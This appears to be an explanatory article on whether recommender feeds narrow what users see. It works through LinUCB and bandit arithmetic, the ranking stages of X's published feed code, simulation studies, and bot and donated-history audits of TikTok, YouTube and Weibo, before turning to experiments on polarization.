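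The comics experiment by Leqi and colleagues comes closest to measuring taste itself. Participants in the main comparison read comics in fixed sequences, so no algorithm could get better at picking comics for them. Readers differed in whether repetition or variety suited them. Leqi and colleagues chose comics partly because few people have strong tastes in them. They expected recommendations to have less effect in areas such as music, where most people already know what they like. The same may be true of politics.

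## From a simple bandit to a working news feed

In the earlier examples, an algorithm could pick "sport" again and again, but a real feed picks individual articles, most of which go stale within hours or days. The feed can narrow to one type of content only if what the system learns from today's articles affects how it ranks tomorrow's.

### How a click spreads to similar articles

A system that kept a separate click rate for every article could favor popular articles, but it couldn't fill one reader's feed with football. Even if a reader clicked on thirty football reports in a week, each click would count only toward that one report, which would then disappear, so the system would have no estimate of that reader's interest in football.

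A system describes each article by *features*, such as topic or outlet, so that it can apply what it learns from one article to others. Many systems use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar articles get similar lists.

LinUCB, the algorithm tested on logs from Yahoo's front page, is an early example. Li and colleagues designed it for a site where editors kept adding and removing articles and many visitors had no history. It predicts an article's click rate as a weighted sum of features and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

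score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + α × uncertainty

The x's are the features, the θ's are weights that the algorithm learns from clicks, and α sets how much it explores.

In the basic version, each article has its own weights, which describe the kind of visitor who clicks on it. These weights are discarded when the article is removed, so a click on one football report doesn't affect how the next one is recommended. The *hybrid* version adds weights that all articles share, which remain after any single article is gone.

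To see what shared weights do, suppose the system keeps one set of them for a single reader and describes each article by two numbers, one for sport and one for politics. LinUCB computes

A = I + the sum of xxᵀ over all articles shown

b = the sum of x over all articles clicked

θ = A⁻¹b, and uncertainty = √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

where I is the identity matrix. The reader sees a match report with features (1, 0) and clicks on it. The sport entry of A rises from 1 to 2 and b becomes (1, 0), so the weight for sport rises from 0 to 0.5. With α = 0.5, the scores of three other articles are:

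| Article | Features (sport, politics) | Before | If the reader clicked | If the reader ignored the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another match report | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Public money for a stadium | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| An election | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The reader hasn't seen any of these articles, and they may not have existed at the time of the click. The stadium article also gains, because it is partly about sport.

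The ranking at this stage depends heavily on α. Li and colleagues' formula for 95% confidence gives an α of about 2.4, which would still rank the election article above the second match report because the algorithm has less data on politics. But Li and colleagues note that this α may be larger than necessary and that tuning it may increase clicks. A designer who lowers α for this reason also makes the feed follow the first clicks more closely.

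If every article belongs to exactly one type, with a feature of 1 for that type and 0 for all others, the score simplifies to

score = clicks on the type / (N + 1) + α / √(N + 1)

where N is the number of articles of that type that the reader has seen. This is nearly the UCB index with types as arms, so a feed can narrow to one type even if no article lasts more than an hour. One difference is that the bonus doesn't grow over time. For user S, who clicks on 10% of type A articles and 2% of type B articles, the bonus for B falls below the gap of 8 percentage points after about 39 B articles with α = 0.5. From then on, the algorithm has little reason to return to B, whereas UCB1 would always do so eventually.

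The features also determine which types a feed can narrow to. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured this with embeddings of political YouTube videos, using constructed viewing histories that contained only abortion videos from one political side. Abortion videos from the opposite side had an average similarity of 0.61 to these histories, compared with 0.33 for videos from the same side about other topics.

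With these embeddings, someone who watches conservative videos about abortion would get liberal videos about abortion before conservative videos about immigration, so the feed would narrow by topic first. But when all the candidates were about the same topic, ranking by similarity favored the political side that matched the viewer's history, so the feed could narrow by side as well.

### From thousands of posts to a screenful

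The For You feed of the social network X (2026), which publishes its code, is one of the best-documented current feeds. A Russian news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), describes a release on August 13 that added the working ranking weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, traces how a few thousand candidate posts become a feed of 35. X carries much besides news, but the order of its feed's stages is common in large feeds.

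**Retrieval.** X gathers candidate posts from two main sources. It takes recent posts from accounts the user follows, and it searches all of X for posts whose embeddings best match an embedding of the user, which reflects the user's recent activity.

The search strengthens concentration, because a post that is unlike the user's history may never reach the ranking stage. Suppose the user's embedding is 0.6 for sport and 0.5 for politics, and the pool contains 1,000 posts purely about sport and 1,000 purely about politics. X scores each post by multiplying the matching numbers in the user's and post's embeddings and adding the results, so each sport post scores 0.6 and each politics post 0.5. The 1,000 highest-scoring posts are then all about sport, even though the user only slightly prefers it. Real posts mix more topics, so the search usually doesn't exclude a topic this completely.

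Followed accounts work against this concentration because the list of followed accounts changes only when the user edits it, not with every click. But they add little variety for someone who follows only football clubs.

X also drops posts that are too old or that the user has already seen. These filters keep the feed from repeating one article forever, but they don't limit how much of it a single type of content can fill.

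**Ranking.** A neural network predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in about 60 ways, such as liking, replying or blocking the author. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. This stage strengthens concentration by the corner argument, because the objective is again a sum of expected reactions. The network also scores each post independently of the other candidates, so nine football posts earlier in the feed don't lower the score of the tenth, even if the reader is tired of football by then.

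X then keeps the 50 posts with the highest final scores, without a random draw. (The extra 15 replace posts that fail later checks.) The feed can still contain both types, because posts of the same type differ in appeal. User W, for example, clicks on 5% of type A and 4% of type B. If there are 1,000 candidates of each type, and the predictions for individual posts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, about 42 of the top 50 are type A. If the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, practically all 50 are. A model that is better at separating good posts from bad ones within a type therefore lets more posts of the weaker type into the feed. User S would get only type A in both cases, because a gap of 8 points is too large for a good B post to overcome.

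Negative reactions have much larger weights than likes. *X AI Algorithm Update*, a reading of the early December release by a user named Mick, gives weights of −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like. At those weights, a predicted 0.5% chance of "not interested" would cancel out a 39% chance of a like. This probably lowers the scores of unfamiliar types of content, which are more likely to get that reaction.

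**Re-ranking.** The feed then adjusts the posts' scores. According to the walkthrough, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and the share never drops below 25%. This limits how much of the feed one author can fill, but 35 football posts by 35 different authors would avoid this penalty. Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, which could increase or reduce variety, depending on whom the user follows.

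The last adjustment can act on types directly. X uses a *determinantal point process*, a method for choosing a set of items that are good individually and different from one another. In the standard form, two posts with quality scores q₁ and q₂ and a similarity of s have a joint value of

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

A pair of posts with a similarity of 0.9 keeps 19% of its value, and a pair with a similarity of 0.2 keeps 96%. X sets the trade-off between scores and variety at 0.65, where values near 1 favor scores and values near 0 favor variety. This step weakens concentration, but it considers only about the top 150 posts. If retrieval and ranking have filled those places with football, it can only choose between different kinds of football posts.

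**Exploration.** In the August code, X could lift one post to about position 15 or 16 in the feed if the post had fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. Mick reports that by December the follower limit was 50,000, and X tried new posts only on people who could read the language the posts were written in.

One post in 35 is about 3% of the feed, similar to ε-greedy with ε = 0.03. But ε-greedy picks at random from everything, while X picks from the candidates already gathered for this user, so a football fan will often get a post from an unknown football account. The slot helps X learn about new posts but little about what else the fan might like, so it weakens concentration only slightly.

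### Where the bandit model fits

Some products run bandits. Spotify's home page uses one to choose the mix of music and podcasts. X's August code contains one as an optional way to fill the exploration slot. It works like Thompson sampling, with new posts as the arms and likes as the reward. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found it switched off by default, and even when it is on, it chooses one post out of 35.

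The rest of X's feed is only approximately a bandit. The ranking stage resembles one in that it is designed to maximize expected reward and gets no direct feedback on posts the user didn't see. But the published scoring formula has no bonus for uncertainty, so it is closest to a greedy algorithm. Most of the variety comes from other sources, such as followed accounts and the constant supply of new posts.

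A large platform also learns from all its readers, so it can predict how one reader will respond to politics from people with similar histories, without showing that reader any politics. The Lai–Robbins bound then no longer guarantees that type B will be shown a minimum number of times, because it assumes that the algorithm can learn about a reader only from that reader's own clicks. User W's feed could narrow in days rather than decades. Shared learning also makes it less likely that a few unlucky early clicks will hide a type for good, although it helps less if the reader's tastes are unusual.

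A working feed may also respond more slowly than a textbook bandit, which updates after every click. X can store up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and reuse them when the user refreshes the feed, so a click may not affect the next screen.

### What simulated feeds do

You can tell from the code whether each stage narrows or widens the range of content in a feed, but not how large the combined effect is. Researchers have mostly studied the combined effect with simulations, because few can run experiments on a platform.

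Ghasemian and colleagues measured the first push on real recommendations. Automated accounts replayed the viewing histories of 97 American adults and collected the 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each history. Three large language models (LLMs) then reordered these videos to fit the last ten videos watched. For right-leaning histories, the entropy of political leanings in the top ten fell from 1.51 in YouTube's order to about 1.3. Sorting by embedding similarity had about the same effect, so the narrowing seems to come from matching the history rather than from the LLMs themselves. When the researchers also told the LLMs to broaden the range of topics and viewpoints, the entropy returned to about YouTube's level.

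Nobody watched the reordered lists, so the study has no feedback loop. It also can't rule out narrowing in YouTube's own system. Videos that shared the history's leaning ranked no higher than the others in YouTube's order, but YouTube had already chosen all 30 candidates, and Ghasemian and colleagues could only reorder them.

*Understanding the Information Cocoon* (Wang, Huang and Sang, 2025) tested seven recommenders in a closed loop over several rounds, using simulated clicks on articles from Microsoft News and a Norwegian newspaper. For most of the recommenders, the number of topics in a user's top 20 articles fell over the rounds, but the typical feed did not narrow to a single topic. On the Microsoft data, which have 20 topics, the final lists covered an average of 4.6 topics under NAML, the narrowest recommender, and 7.4 under DKN, the broadest.

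Topic counts are a crude measure of variety, and the study's entropy figures are hard to trust. If the unit is bits, NAML's entropy of 1.25 corresponds to about 2.4 effective topics. But the entropy of 2.79 reported for a third recommender, LSTUR, exceeds the maximum of 2.6 bits for its average of 6.1 topics per list.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between NAML and DKN to their inputs. NAML uses each article's topic label, while DKN adds links between the people, places and things that articles mention. This fits the idea that features determine what a feed narrows to, though the two recommenders also differ in other ways. On the Norwegian data, DKN's lists covered 5.1 topics, only slightly more than the 5.0 covered by several other recommenders. Adding some random exploration to one recommender left its topic count at about 5 on the Microsoft data.

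*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, a 2026 simulation study, compared two generative recommenders with two conventional ones on Amazon data. A generative recommender describes each product by a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and recommends a product by generating its codes one at a time. The study simulated about 5,000 users for office products and 19,000 for toys. In each of 15 rounds, the system showed every user five products, an LLM playing the user picked one, and the system retrained on those choices.

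The variety of categories within a user's list fell in most cases, usually faster under the conventional systems. The exception was one generative system on toys, where, at one level of detail, the entropy of its lists stayed about 50% above its starting value throughout. The conventional systems also tended to make different users' lists more alike. After the last round on office products, two users' lists overlapped by 22% on average under one conventional system and by 6% under one generative system.

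The codes show that a system can narrow to a few types of content while still varying the items. When a generative system called TIGER recommended office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations at the start and 87% at the end. The finest codes lost much less variety, so TIGER was still recommending different products, but from far fewer groups of similar ones. However, the 87% combines all users, so it mainly shows that recommendations across the platform shifted towards a few groups. It could be the same whether or not each user's list had narrowed.

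The 3-billion-parameter version of the other generative system kept 129 first codes in use, about twice as many as the half-billion-parameter version, which kept 63. Narrowing therefore depends on the model's capacity as well as on the objective.

### Why the simulated user matters

In that simulation, the LLM had to pick one of the five products every time. If all five were printer paper, the system would record another choice of printer paper, even if the user would have bought nothing. A person who ignored all five would give the system a reason to try something else. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't calibrate the simulated users against real behavior and ran each setting only once, so the speed of the narrowing is weak evidence of how quickly it would happen with real people.

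The user model has an even larger effect in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). The paper simulated two years of Amazon purchases and of music listening on Last.fm, with eight recommenders that retrained every month. For each choice, a user followed the recommender with a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*, and otherwise chose independently. The adoption rate ranged from 0 to 1 across simulations.

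Barlacchi and colleagues measured how unevenly each user's consumption was spread over items, using the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when a user consumes all their items equally and approaches 1 when one item dominates. The coefficient rose over time at every adoption rate, and they conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what individuals consume. But at an adoption rate of 0, users never follow a recommendation, so the narrowing there must come from the rules for independent choices.

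Those rules favor repetition. Of the items that a user considers, 40% are the most popular overall, 40% are the ones the user has consumed most often, and only 20% are new to the user. The user then chooses with probability proportional to e^(V/τ), where τ controls how random the choice is and the main part of V is

user's Gini coefficient × ln(1 + past purchases of the item by everyone)

A simulated user with more uneven consumption is therefore drawn more strongly to popular items, which can make consumption more uneven still. This is a feedback loop within the simulated user. For example, if one item has 1,000 past purchases, another has 10, and τ = 1, a user with a Gini coefficient of 0.3 is about 4 times as likely to choose the popular item as the other one. At 0.6, the user is about 15 times as likely to choose it.

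Comparing different adoption rates at the end of the two years better isolates the recommender's effect. On Last.fm, users who relied more on recommendations ended up with more even listening under all eight recommenders. On Amazon, the effect was small and varied between recommenders. Barlacchi and colleagues call the gain in diversity illusory because consumption still becomes more uneven over time. But if consumption becomes more uneven without recommendations than with them, the recommender has slowed the narrowing in this model.

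Consumption can become more even without covering a wider range. The Gini coefficient is 0 both for someone who listens to two artists equally often and for someone who listens to 200 equally often. In a study of one recommender on Last.fm, users mostly spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

Consumption across the whole platform can become more concentrated at the same time. Under that same recommender on Amazon, the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did, because purchases shifted towards items that were already popular.

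## How narrow real feeds become

Researchers measure real feeds in two main ways. Some ask people to donate their viewing histories, which TikTok and other platforms let users download. Others run bots that behave like a user with a fixed interest and record what the platform shows them. Most of the detailed recent work concerns TikTok, whose For You feed plays one short video after another and learns from what the user watches, likes and skips.

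None of the studies below found a feed that had narrowed to a single type of content. The closest were the feeds of some TikTok bots, which became roughly 70–80% cooking videos.

### Donated viewing histories

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, analyzed the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 TikTok users. They wanted to know how many of these videos TikTok had chosen because of the user's interests. TikTok doesn't publish this, so they inferred it from links between videos. A video counted as "exploit" if, for example, it

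- came from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos,
- shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end, or
- shared a hashtag with any earlier video that the user had saved as a favorite.

All videos without such a link counted as "explore".

A little over half of the videos got the exploit label, and this share hardly changed after the first 100 videos. But two videos can share a hashtag by chance, and when the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still got the label. Allowing for this, they concluded that TikTok exploits users' interests in 30–50% of the first thousand videos. A slightly different correction gives about 38%, the solution to p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, where p is the share of videos that are personalized and 20% of the others match by chance.

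This percentage is a poor measure of how many types of content a user sees. Suppose someone watches videos about football, cats and baking to the end. Any of the next 50 videos that shares a hashtag with one of them counts as exploit, so a feed split evenly between the three subjects could be 100% exploit even though its effective number of types is three. Hashtags are also a rough guide to content. Masood and colleagues cite two videos tagged #reddye, one about hair dye and the other about food coloring.

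The share of exploit videos varied widely among users, averaging 74% in the top quarter and 31% in the bottom quarter. Users in the top quarter liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the bottom quarter. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalization, but their exploit label depends on likes and follows, so part of the difference between the groups comes from how the label is defined.

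A thousand videos is also only about three days of viewing for the TikTok users who donated their data to Masood and colleagues, since they saw an average of 332 a day. On a typical day, TikTok showed each of them videos from more than 50 of the study's 100 content clusters. The top five clusters took up about half of a day's viewing time, but they kept changing, so over the whole period the top five took up only 21% of the median user's time.

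Some of the daily concentration is chance, because the top five clusters are picked after the day's viewing is known. If 332 videos fell at random on 100 equally likely clusters, the day's top five would contain about 12% of them instead of 5%, which is still far below half. However, the concentration figures are shares of viewing time, and users can skip what doesn't interest them, so the feed itself was probably more varied than the figures suggest.

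In the histories, the videos TikTok showed after a like were, on average, less similar to the liked video than the ones it showed before. Masood and colleagues found this by comparing each liked video with the 10, 50 or 100 videos before and after it. Many users expect TikTok to show more of the same right after a like, as a bandit that updates after every click might do. The drop in similarity may occur because people are more likely to like a video after seeing several of the same kind, or because TikTok explores more after a like.

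### Automated accounts on TikTok

A donated history reflects both TikTok's recommendations and the user's choices. Researchers control how a bot behaves, so they can compare feeds under known conditions.

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits, including parts of the one by Vombatkere and colleagues. In January and February 2025, they ran new accounts through four sessions of 250 videos each. Some accounts liked, or spent longer watching, videos with hashtags from a preset list covering films, food, games, pets, comedy and relationships.

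About 36% of the videos these accounts saw matched the list. Mosnar and colleagues compare this to the earlier 30–50%, although that figure came from links between videos rather than a list of interests. A feed isn't narrow when 36% of its videos are spread over six broad subjects. The matching was also loose, because a listed word could be part of a longer hashtag. For example, #education would seem to count as a match for "cat".

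The share of matching videos rose steadily for accounts that watched them for longer. For accounts that liked them, it fell at first and then rose sharply after about 1,000 videos. Mosnar and colleagues interpret the second pattern as exploration followed by strong exploitation. But four sessions of 250 videos add up to only 1,000, so it is unclear how much data the second phase is based on. When the researchers later requested the accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing. TikTok's website seems not to record these actions properly even for real users. The recommender may therefore never have received the likes that supposedly caused the pattern.

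The paper's main warning is that audits of this kind are hard to reproduce. The code for the earlier audits was incomplete or unavailable, and TikTok banned five of the new accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards. Some results also changed. The earlier audits found that following a creator affected the feed most, but in 2025 watching videos did. The hashtag similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically fell from 35% in one of the earlier audits to 10% in 2025. The results depended on the measure too. Feeds from different countries looked very different when the researchers compared all hashtags, but much less so when one shared hashtag counted as a match.

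*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit from the same institute in Bratislava, gives the most detailed picture of how a TikTok feed develops. The researchers ran 68 accounts that appeared to belong to Americans aged 18 to 24. They gave the accounts an interest in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the belief that the earth is flat, and used cooking as a neutral comparison. For each polarising topic, half of the accounts took one side and half the other, except for four politics accounts that liked both.

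Each account first searched for its subject and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos about it. After a day's wait, it used the For You feed for up to an hour a day, for 15 days in most cases. GPT-4.1 judged whether each video fit the account's interests from its description and audio transcript. The account watched, liked and bookmarked those that fit, and skipped the rest after one or two seconds.

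Thirty-two accounts started with 25 videos about cooking and 25 about one of the divisive topics. The share of the feed matching either interest quickly rose to about 70%, but almost all of those videos were about cooking. Only the politics accounts saw even a few videos on their divisive topic. Another 25 videos about the divisive topic after the third day made little difference.

Another 32 accounts started with only a divisive topic, but they also watched and liked any cooking video TikTok showed them. The table gives the number of videos each group of eight accounts saw. The paper's main text and appendix give different counts for videos on the topic, so the table includes both. The percentages are shares of the appendix totals.

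| Topic | On the topic (main text) | On the topic (appendix) | Cooking (appendix) | Unrelated (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 3,010 (39%) | 714 (9%) | 3,953 (51%) |
| Flat earth | 735 | 472 (5%) | 2,675 (27%) | 6,822 (68%) |
| Vaccines | 126 | 121 (1%) | 510 (5%) | 9,372 (94%) |
| Climate change | 6 | 3 (under 0.1%) | 1,202 (24%) | 3,894 (76%) |

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancies, but the topics are in the same order either way. According to the main text, the eight politics accounts saw about 43 political videos per account per day, while the vaccine accounts saw about one vaccine video.

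The feeds also developed differently. After the first day, politics and cooking together grew to about 60–80% of the politics accounts' feeds, with cooking making up about a quarter, and the mix then stayed fairly stable. Towards the end of the third and sixth days, the share of relevant videos briefly fell to about 20%, which looks like exploration. The flat-earth accounts at first saw more and more videos on their topic, but cooking overtook it after five days. In the vaccine and climate feeds, most videos were unrelated at first, and cooking gradually took over.

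Relevant videos rarely made up more than about 80% of any feed, even though the accounts skipped everything else. If cooking fills 80% of a feed, the effective number of types is at least 1.65, and about 2.6 if the other 20% is spread evenly over ten types. TikTok therefore kept some variety in these narrow feeds despite getting no reward for it.

### Why cooking displaced vaccines but not politics

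Supply is part of the explanation. By the paper's count, cooking hashtags are almost six times as popular as those for US politics and eight times as popular as those for vaccines. A new account will therefore come across cooking videos by chance, like them and get more. But vaccine hashtags are nearly as popular as political ones, and the politics accounts still saw 25 to 40 times as many videos on their topic as the vaccine accounts did on theirs. The flat-earth accounts saw four to six times as many as the vaccine accounts, even though flat-earth hashtags are almost 40 times less popular than vaccine hashtags.

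Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok may treat topics associated with misinformation differently. Some searches, often about climate change, returned a notice that the topic was unavailable. The vaccine results fit this explanation, since accounts that liked anti-vaccine videos saw only about two vaccine videos on average. The flat-earth results don't fit it, because accounts that posed as believers got most of the flat-earth videos, while accounts that liked debunking videos saw about eight on average.

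The bots' own behavior may have contributed. They liked every cooking video, but they liked a vaccine video only if it took the side the bot was set up to favor. A system that maximizes likes would learn that cooking videos get them more reliably. By the corner argument, it should drop vaccine videos, even though the researchers designed the account to show interest in them. But the politics accounts followed the same rule and kept getting politics, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

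The vaccine counts are also so low that labeling errors could distort them. In a test, GPT-4.1 identified the topic of 95% of videos correctly, and all its errors were videos wrongly labeled as being about vaccines. If it mislabeled 1% of unrelated videos this way, a feed of 10,000 videos with none about vaccines would appear to contain 100 vaccine videos.

Within politics, the feeds were mostly one-sided. Accounts that liked videos from one side got mainly videos from that side, with no trend over the 15 days. The four accounts that liked both sides equally, which ran for nine days in January 2026, mostly got left-leaning videos. The left-leaning share rose from about 85% to 90% (−0.7 to −0.8 on the paper's index of the balance between the sides). So an account that responds equally to two types of content doesn't necessarily get an even mix.

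Pecher and colleagues think current events may have caused this tilt. Earlier audits they cite found that TikTok leaned towards Republican content during the 2024 presidential campaign. The 2026 result comes from only four accounts over nine days, so it can't show that TikTok has a lasting preference.

Bots with one or two fixed interests are useful for testing how far a feed narrows when the user's behavior is extreme and consistent. Because the bots' interests never change, any narrowing must come from the platform's selection and the supply of videos. Tests with these bots can't show how common such feeds are, or whether a narrow feed changes what people like. The bots also send much stronger signals than most people. Pecher and colleagues' bots liked every relevant video, which in some cases meant most of the feed, whereas the two people whose behavior *PersonaAct* recorded liked 6–7%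 of the videos they saw. Someone with ten moderate interests would probably get a much more varied feed than these bots.

### Away from politics on YouTube

A feed can also move away from the content a user starts with. Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, started from short videos about the 2024 election in Taiwan, the territorial dispute in the South China Sea, and general subjects. From each video, they scrolled through the next 50 recommendations, watching each one for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute. The three sets together contain 685,842 videos.

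GPT-4o sorted the videos into politics, entertainment and everything else. Relevance to the original subject fell almost to zero with the first recommendation, and entertainment soon dominated. Among the general videos, politics also fell almost to zero, from about 10% at the start. Watching for longer didn't keep the feed on the subject.

This drift differs from the narrowing that the bandit hypothesis describes. Every session began in a fresh browser without a login or viewing history, and the bot gave every video about the same amount of time, so YouTube had little evidence that this viewer preferred politics. The audit therefore shows what YouTube offers when it has almost no data about the viewer. Of the three patterns, the drift matches the one in which the platform tilts towards entertainment for everyone. This is consistent with the TikTok audit, where the politics accounts gave a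 clear signal and kept getting politics.

Huang and Yang (2024), in *Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube*, studied the same trend on a larger scale, analyzing more than 1.7 million YouTube recommendations from 2019 to see how the algorithm treated news compared with other subjects. They were concerned that personalization could make exposure to news more unequal, as a feed narrowed to a few interests would show less news to people who already rarely click on it.

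### Narrow feeds within broad categories

A feed can also keep the same mix of broad categories while it narrows within them.

Sukiennik, Li and Gao (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, studied how narrow feeds become using a year of data from a large Chinese short-video platform, which categorizes each video at three levels of detail. They call it a "deep" filter bubble when someone sees narrow content within a broad interest. The proportion of users in a filter bubble stayed about the same over the year, but the category level at which their feeds were narrow changed. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, summarize the study as showing that the filter bubble gets stronger as the categories become more detailed.

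*Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a simulated user who liked history, watched a video about Soviet leaders, and then skipped the next history video because it wasn't about Soviet leaders. The platform would still count both videos as history.

The usual measure in this research is *coverage*:

coverage = number of categories the user has seen ÷ number of categories that exist

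Coverage tends to be lower at finer levels simply because there are more categories to cover. Suppose a platform has 20 broad categories and 400 fine ones. Someone who watches 60 videos could see all 20 broad categories, but at most 60 of the fine ones, or 15%. Low coverage of fine categories therefore does not by itself show that a feed is narrow.

One solution is to compare users with each other at the same level. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) compares each user's coverage with the median. Over seven days, the proportion of users in a filter bubble stayed stable among people who watched at least three videos a day and rose among those who watched fewer. But some users will always be below the median, however varied their feeds are. Low coverage may also only mean that a person rarely uses the app, since someone who watches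 two videos a day can see at most 14 categories in a week.

### News

Much of the early evidence on news concerns politics. In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016), Flaxman, Goel and Rao examined the web browsing of 50,000 Americans. Readers split more along political lines in the articles they reached through social media or search engines than in those they reached by going directly to a news site. But they also saw more articles from the side they disagreed with through these channels. Readers' news can therefore differ more from one another's even as each reader sees a wider range. Both effects were modest because most people got most of their online news by visiting the home pages of mainstream outlets.

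Haim, Graefe and Brosius tested Google News in *Burst of the Filter Bubble?* (2018) and found that personalization had only small effects on content diversity. A more noticeable pattern was that Google News gave some outlets far more space than others, which is again a bias across the whole platform rather than a narrowing of individual feeds.

People can also narrow their news without any personalized ranking. In *Intelligent social bots uncover the link between user preference and diversity of news consumption*, Min, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran 68 bots on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to X, between March and September 2018. Half were assigned to entertainment and half to science and technology. Each bot started by following two or three accounts. It regularly read the 50 latest posts from the accounts it followed, picked a repost on its assigned subject, and followed the account the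 repost came from, up to a limit of 120 accounts. The researchers sorted the posts by time to exclude Weibo's ranking algorithm.

As the bots followed more accounts, their feeds became less focused on their preferred subjects. Entertainment fell from 77% to 64% of the posts that the entertainment bots received, and science and technology fell from 50% to less than 20% of the posts that the science bots received.

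The feeds differed because the bots found different kinds of accounts, even though they all used the same rule to choose them. About 85% of the accounts that the entertainment bots followed specialized in entertainment, so their feeds were fairly narrow. Only 35% of the accounts that the science bots followed specialized in science. People who repost a science article often post about many other things, so the science bots' feeds were broad.

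The entertainment feeds were also narrow within their topic. A single word, typically connected with a celebrity, appeared in up to 40% of entertainment posts on average. For science posts, the figure was no more than 15%, and the most common words were general ones such as "technology" and "market".

The bots can't show how Weibo's ranking would have changed these feeds. They are still a useful comparison, because a feed that is two-thirds entertainment isn't by itself evidence that a recommendation algorithm has narrowed it.

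### Separating the algorithm from the user

Feng and colleagues argue that most measures of variety don't distinguish feeds narrowed by the algorithm from feeds that are narrow because the user keeps choosing the same things. In their simulations, making users more curious changed the variety of their recommendations more than switching to a different recommender did.

*Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) compared MovieLens users who followed recommendations with users who didn't. The range of films narrowed less over time for those who followed them. Users chose for themselves whether to follow recommendations, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

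Another approach is to measure how much content ranking and clicking each filter out. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked at Facebook, did this for 10.1 million American users who had stated their political views. Among articles that users' friends had shared, Facebook's ranking made conservatives about 5% less likely to see one from the opposing side than one from their own, and liberals about 8% less likely. Among the articles they saw, conservatives were a further 17% less likely to click on one from the opposing side, and liberals 6%. But a user's past clicks also influence the ranking, so the two effects aren't fully separate. Facebook has also changed its ranking many times since the study.

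Replacing the user's choices with a bot's gives the clearest separation between the recommender's effect and the user's preferences. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) took real people's viewing histories and had several bots watch the same first part of each. One bot then continued with what the person had actually watched. The others, the *counterfactual bots*, chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next suggested video. Because all the bots started with the same history, comparing them shows how following the recommendations differs from following the person's own choices.

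On average, the counterfactual bots watched less partisan content than the real people had. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan content. In a related test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar recommendations adapted within about 30 videos regardless of the earlier history, while the home page took longer.

These results suggest that heavy viewers of partisan videos mostly seek them out and that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, pull these viewers towards the middle. However, the study measured how partisan the videos were, not how many types of content people saw. A feed could become less partisan and narrower at the same time, for example by replacing a mix of political videos with only comedy. The results also cover only YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change, and other platforms may behave differently.

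*PersonaAct* studied a similar question, how easily a feed changes when its user does. It trained two agents to imitate two real people and ran them on Bilibili, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Kuaishou. After 800 videos on new Bilibili accounts, the number of different categories in 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other. A feed can still be varied after a drop of that size. In a separate run of 400 videos on an established account, the first agent's largest category was comedy, at 17.5% of the feed, and the ten largest categories together made up about half. These shares imply an effective number of types of at least 24, though the categories were fairly fine-grained.

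The agents then reversed their habits for another 400 videos, spending little time on what they had watched at length and more time on what they had skipped. For the first agent on Bilibili, comedy fell to 6.25%, and seven of the ten largest categories were new to the top ten. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two phases, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34. The lowest value was 0.11, for the second agent on Douyin. *PersonaAct* interprets this as a sign that the feed is hard to escape.

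The audit doesn't report a comparison with an agent that kept its old habits. Two batches of 400 videos would differ somewhat even if nothing had changed, so it's unclear how much of each divergence is a response to the new behavior. With only two agents, the differences between platforms could also be due to chance.

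## Whether narrowed feeds change opinions

People with strong political views tend to choose one-sided news, so strong views and one-sided feeds would be correlated even if feeds had no influence. Researchers therefore test whether narrowed feeds change opinions by altering the feeds of randomly chosen people and comparing their opinions with those of a control group.

In these experiments, the types of content are usually left-leaning and right-leaning. *Ideological polarization* means people's opinions on an issue lie far from the middle. *Affective polarization* means people feel much warmer towards their own party than the other. Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a *feeling thermometer*, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50 degrees.

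Researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD) so they can compare results measured on different scales. An effect of 0.12 SD would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

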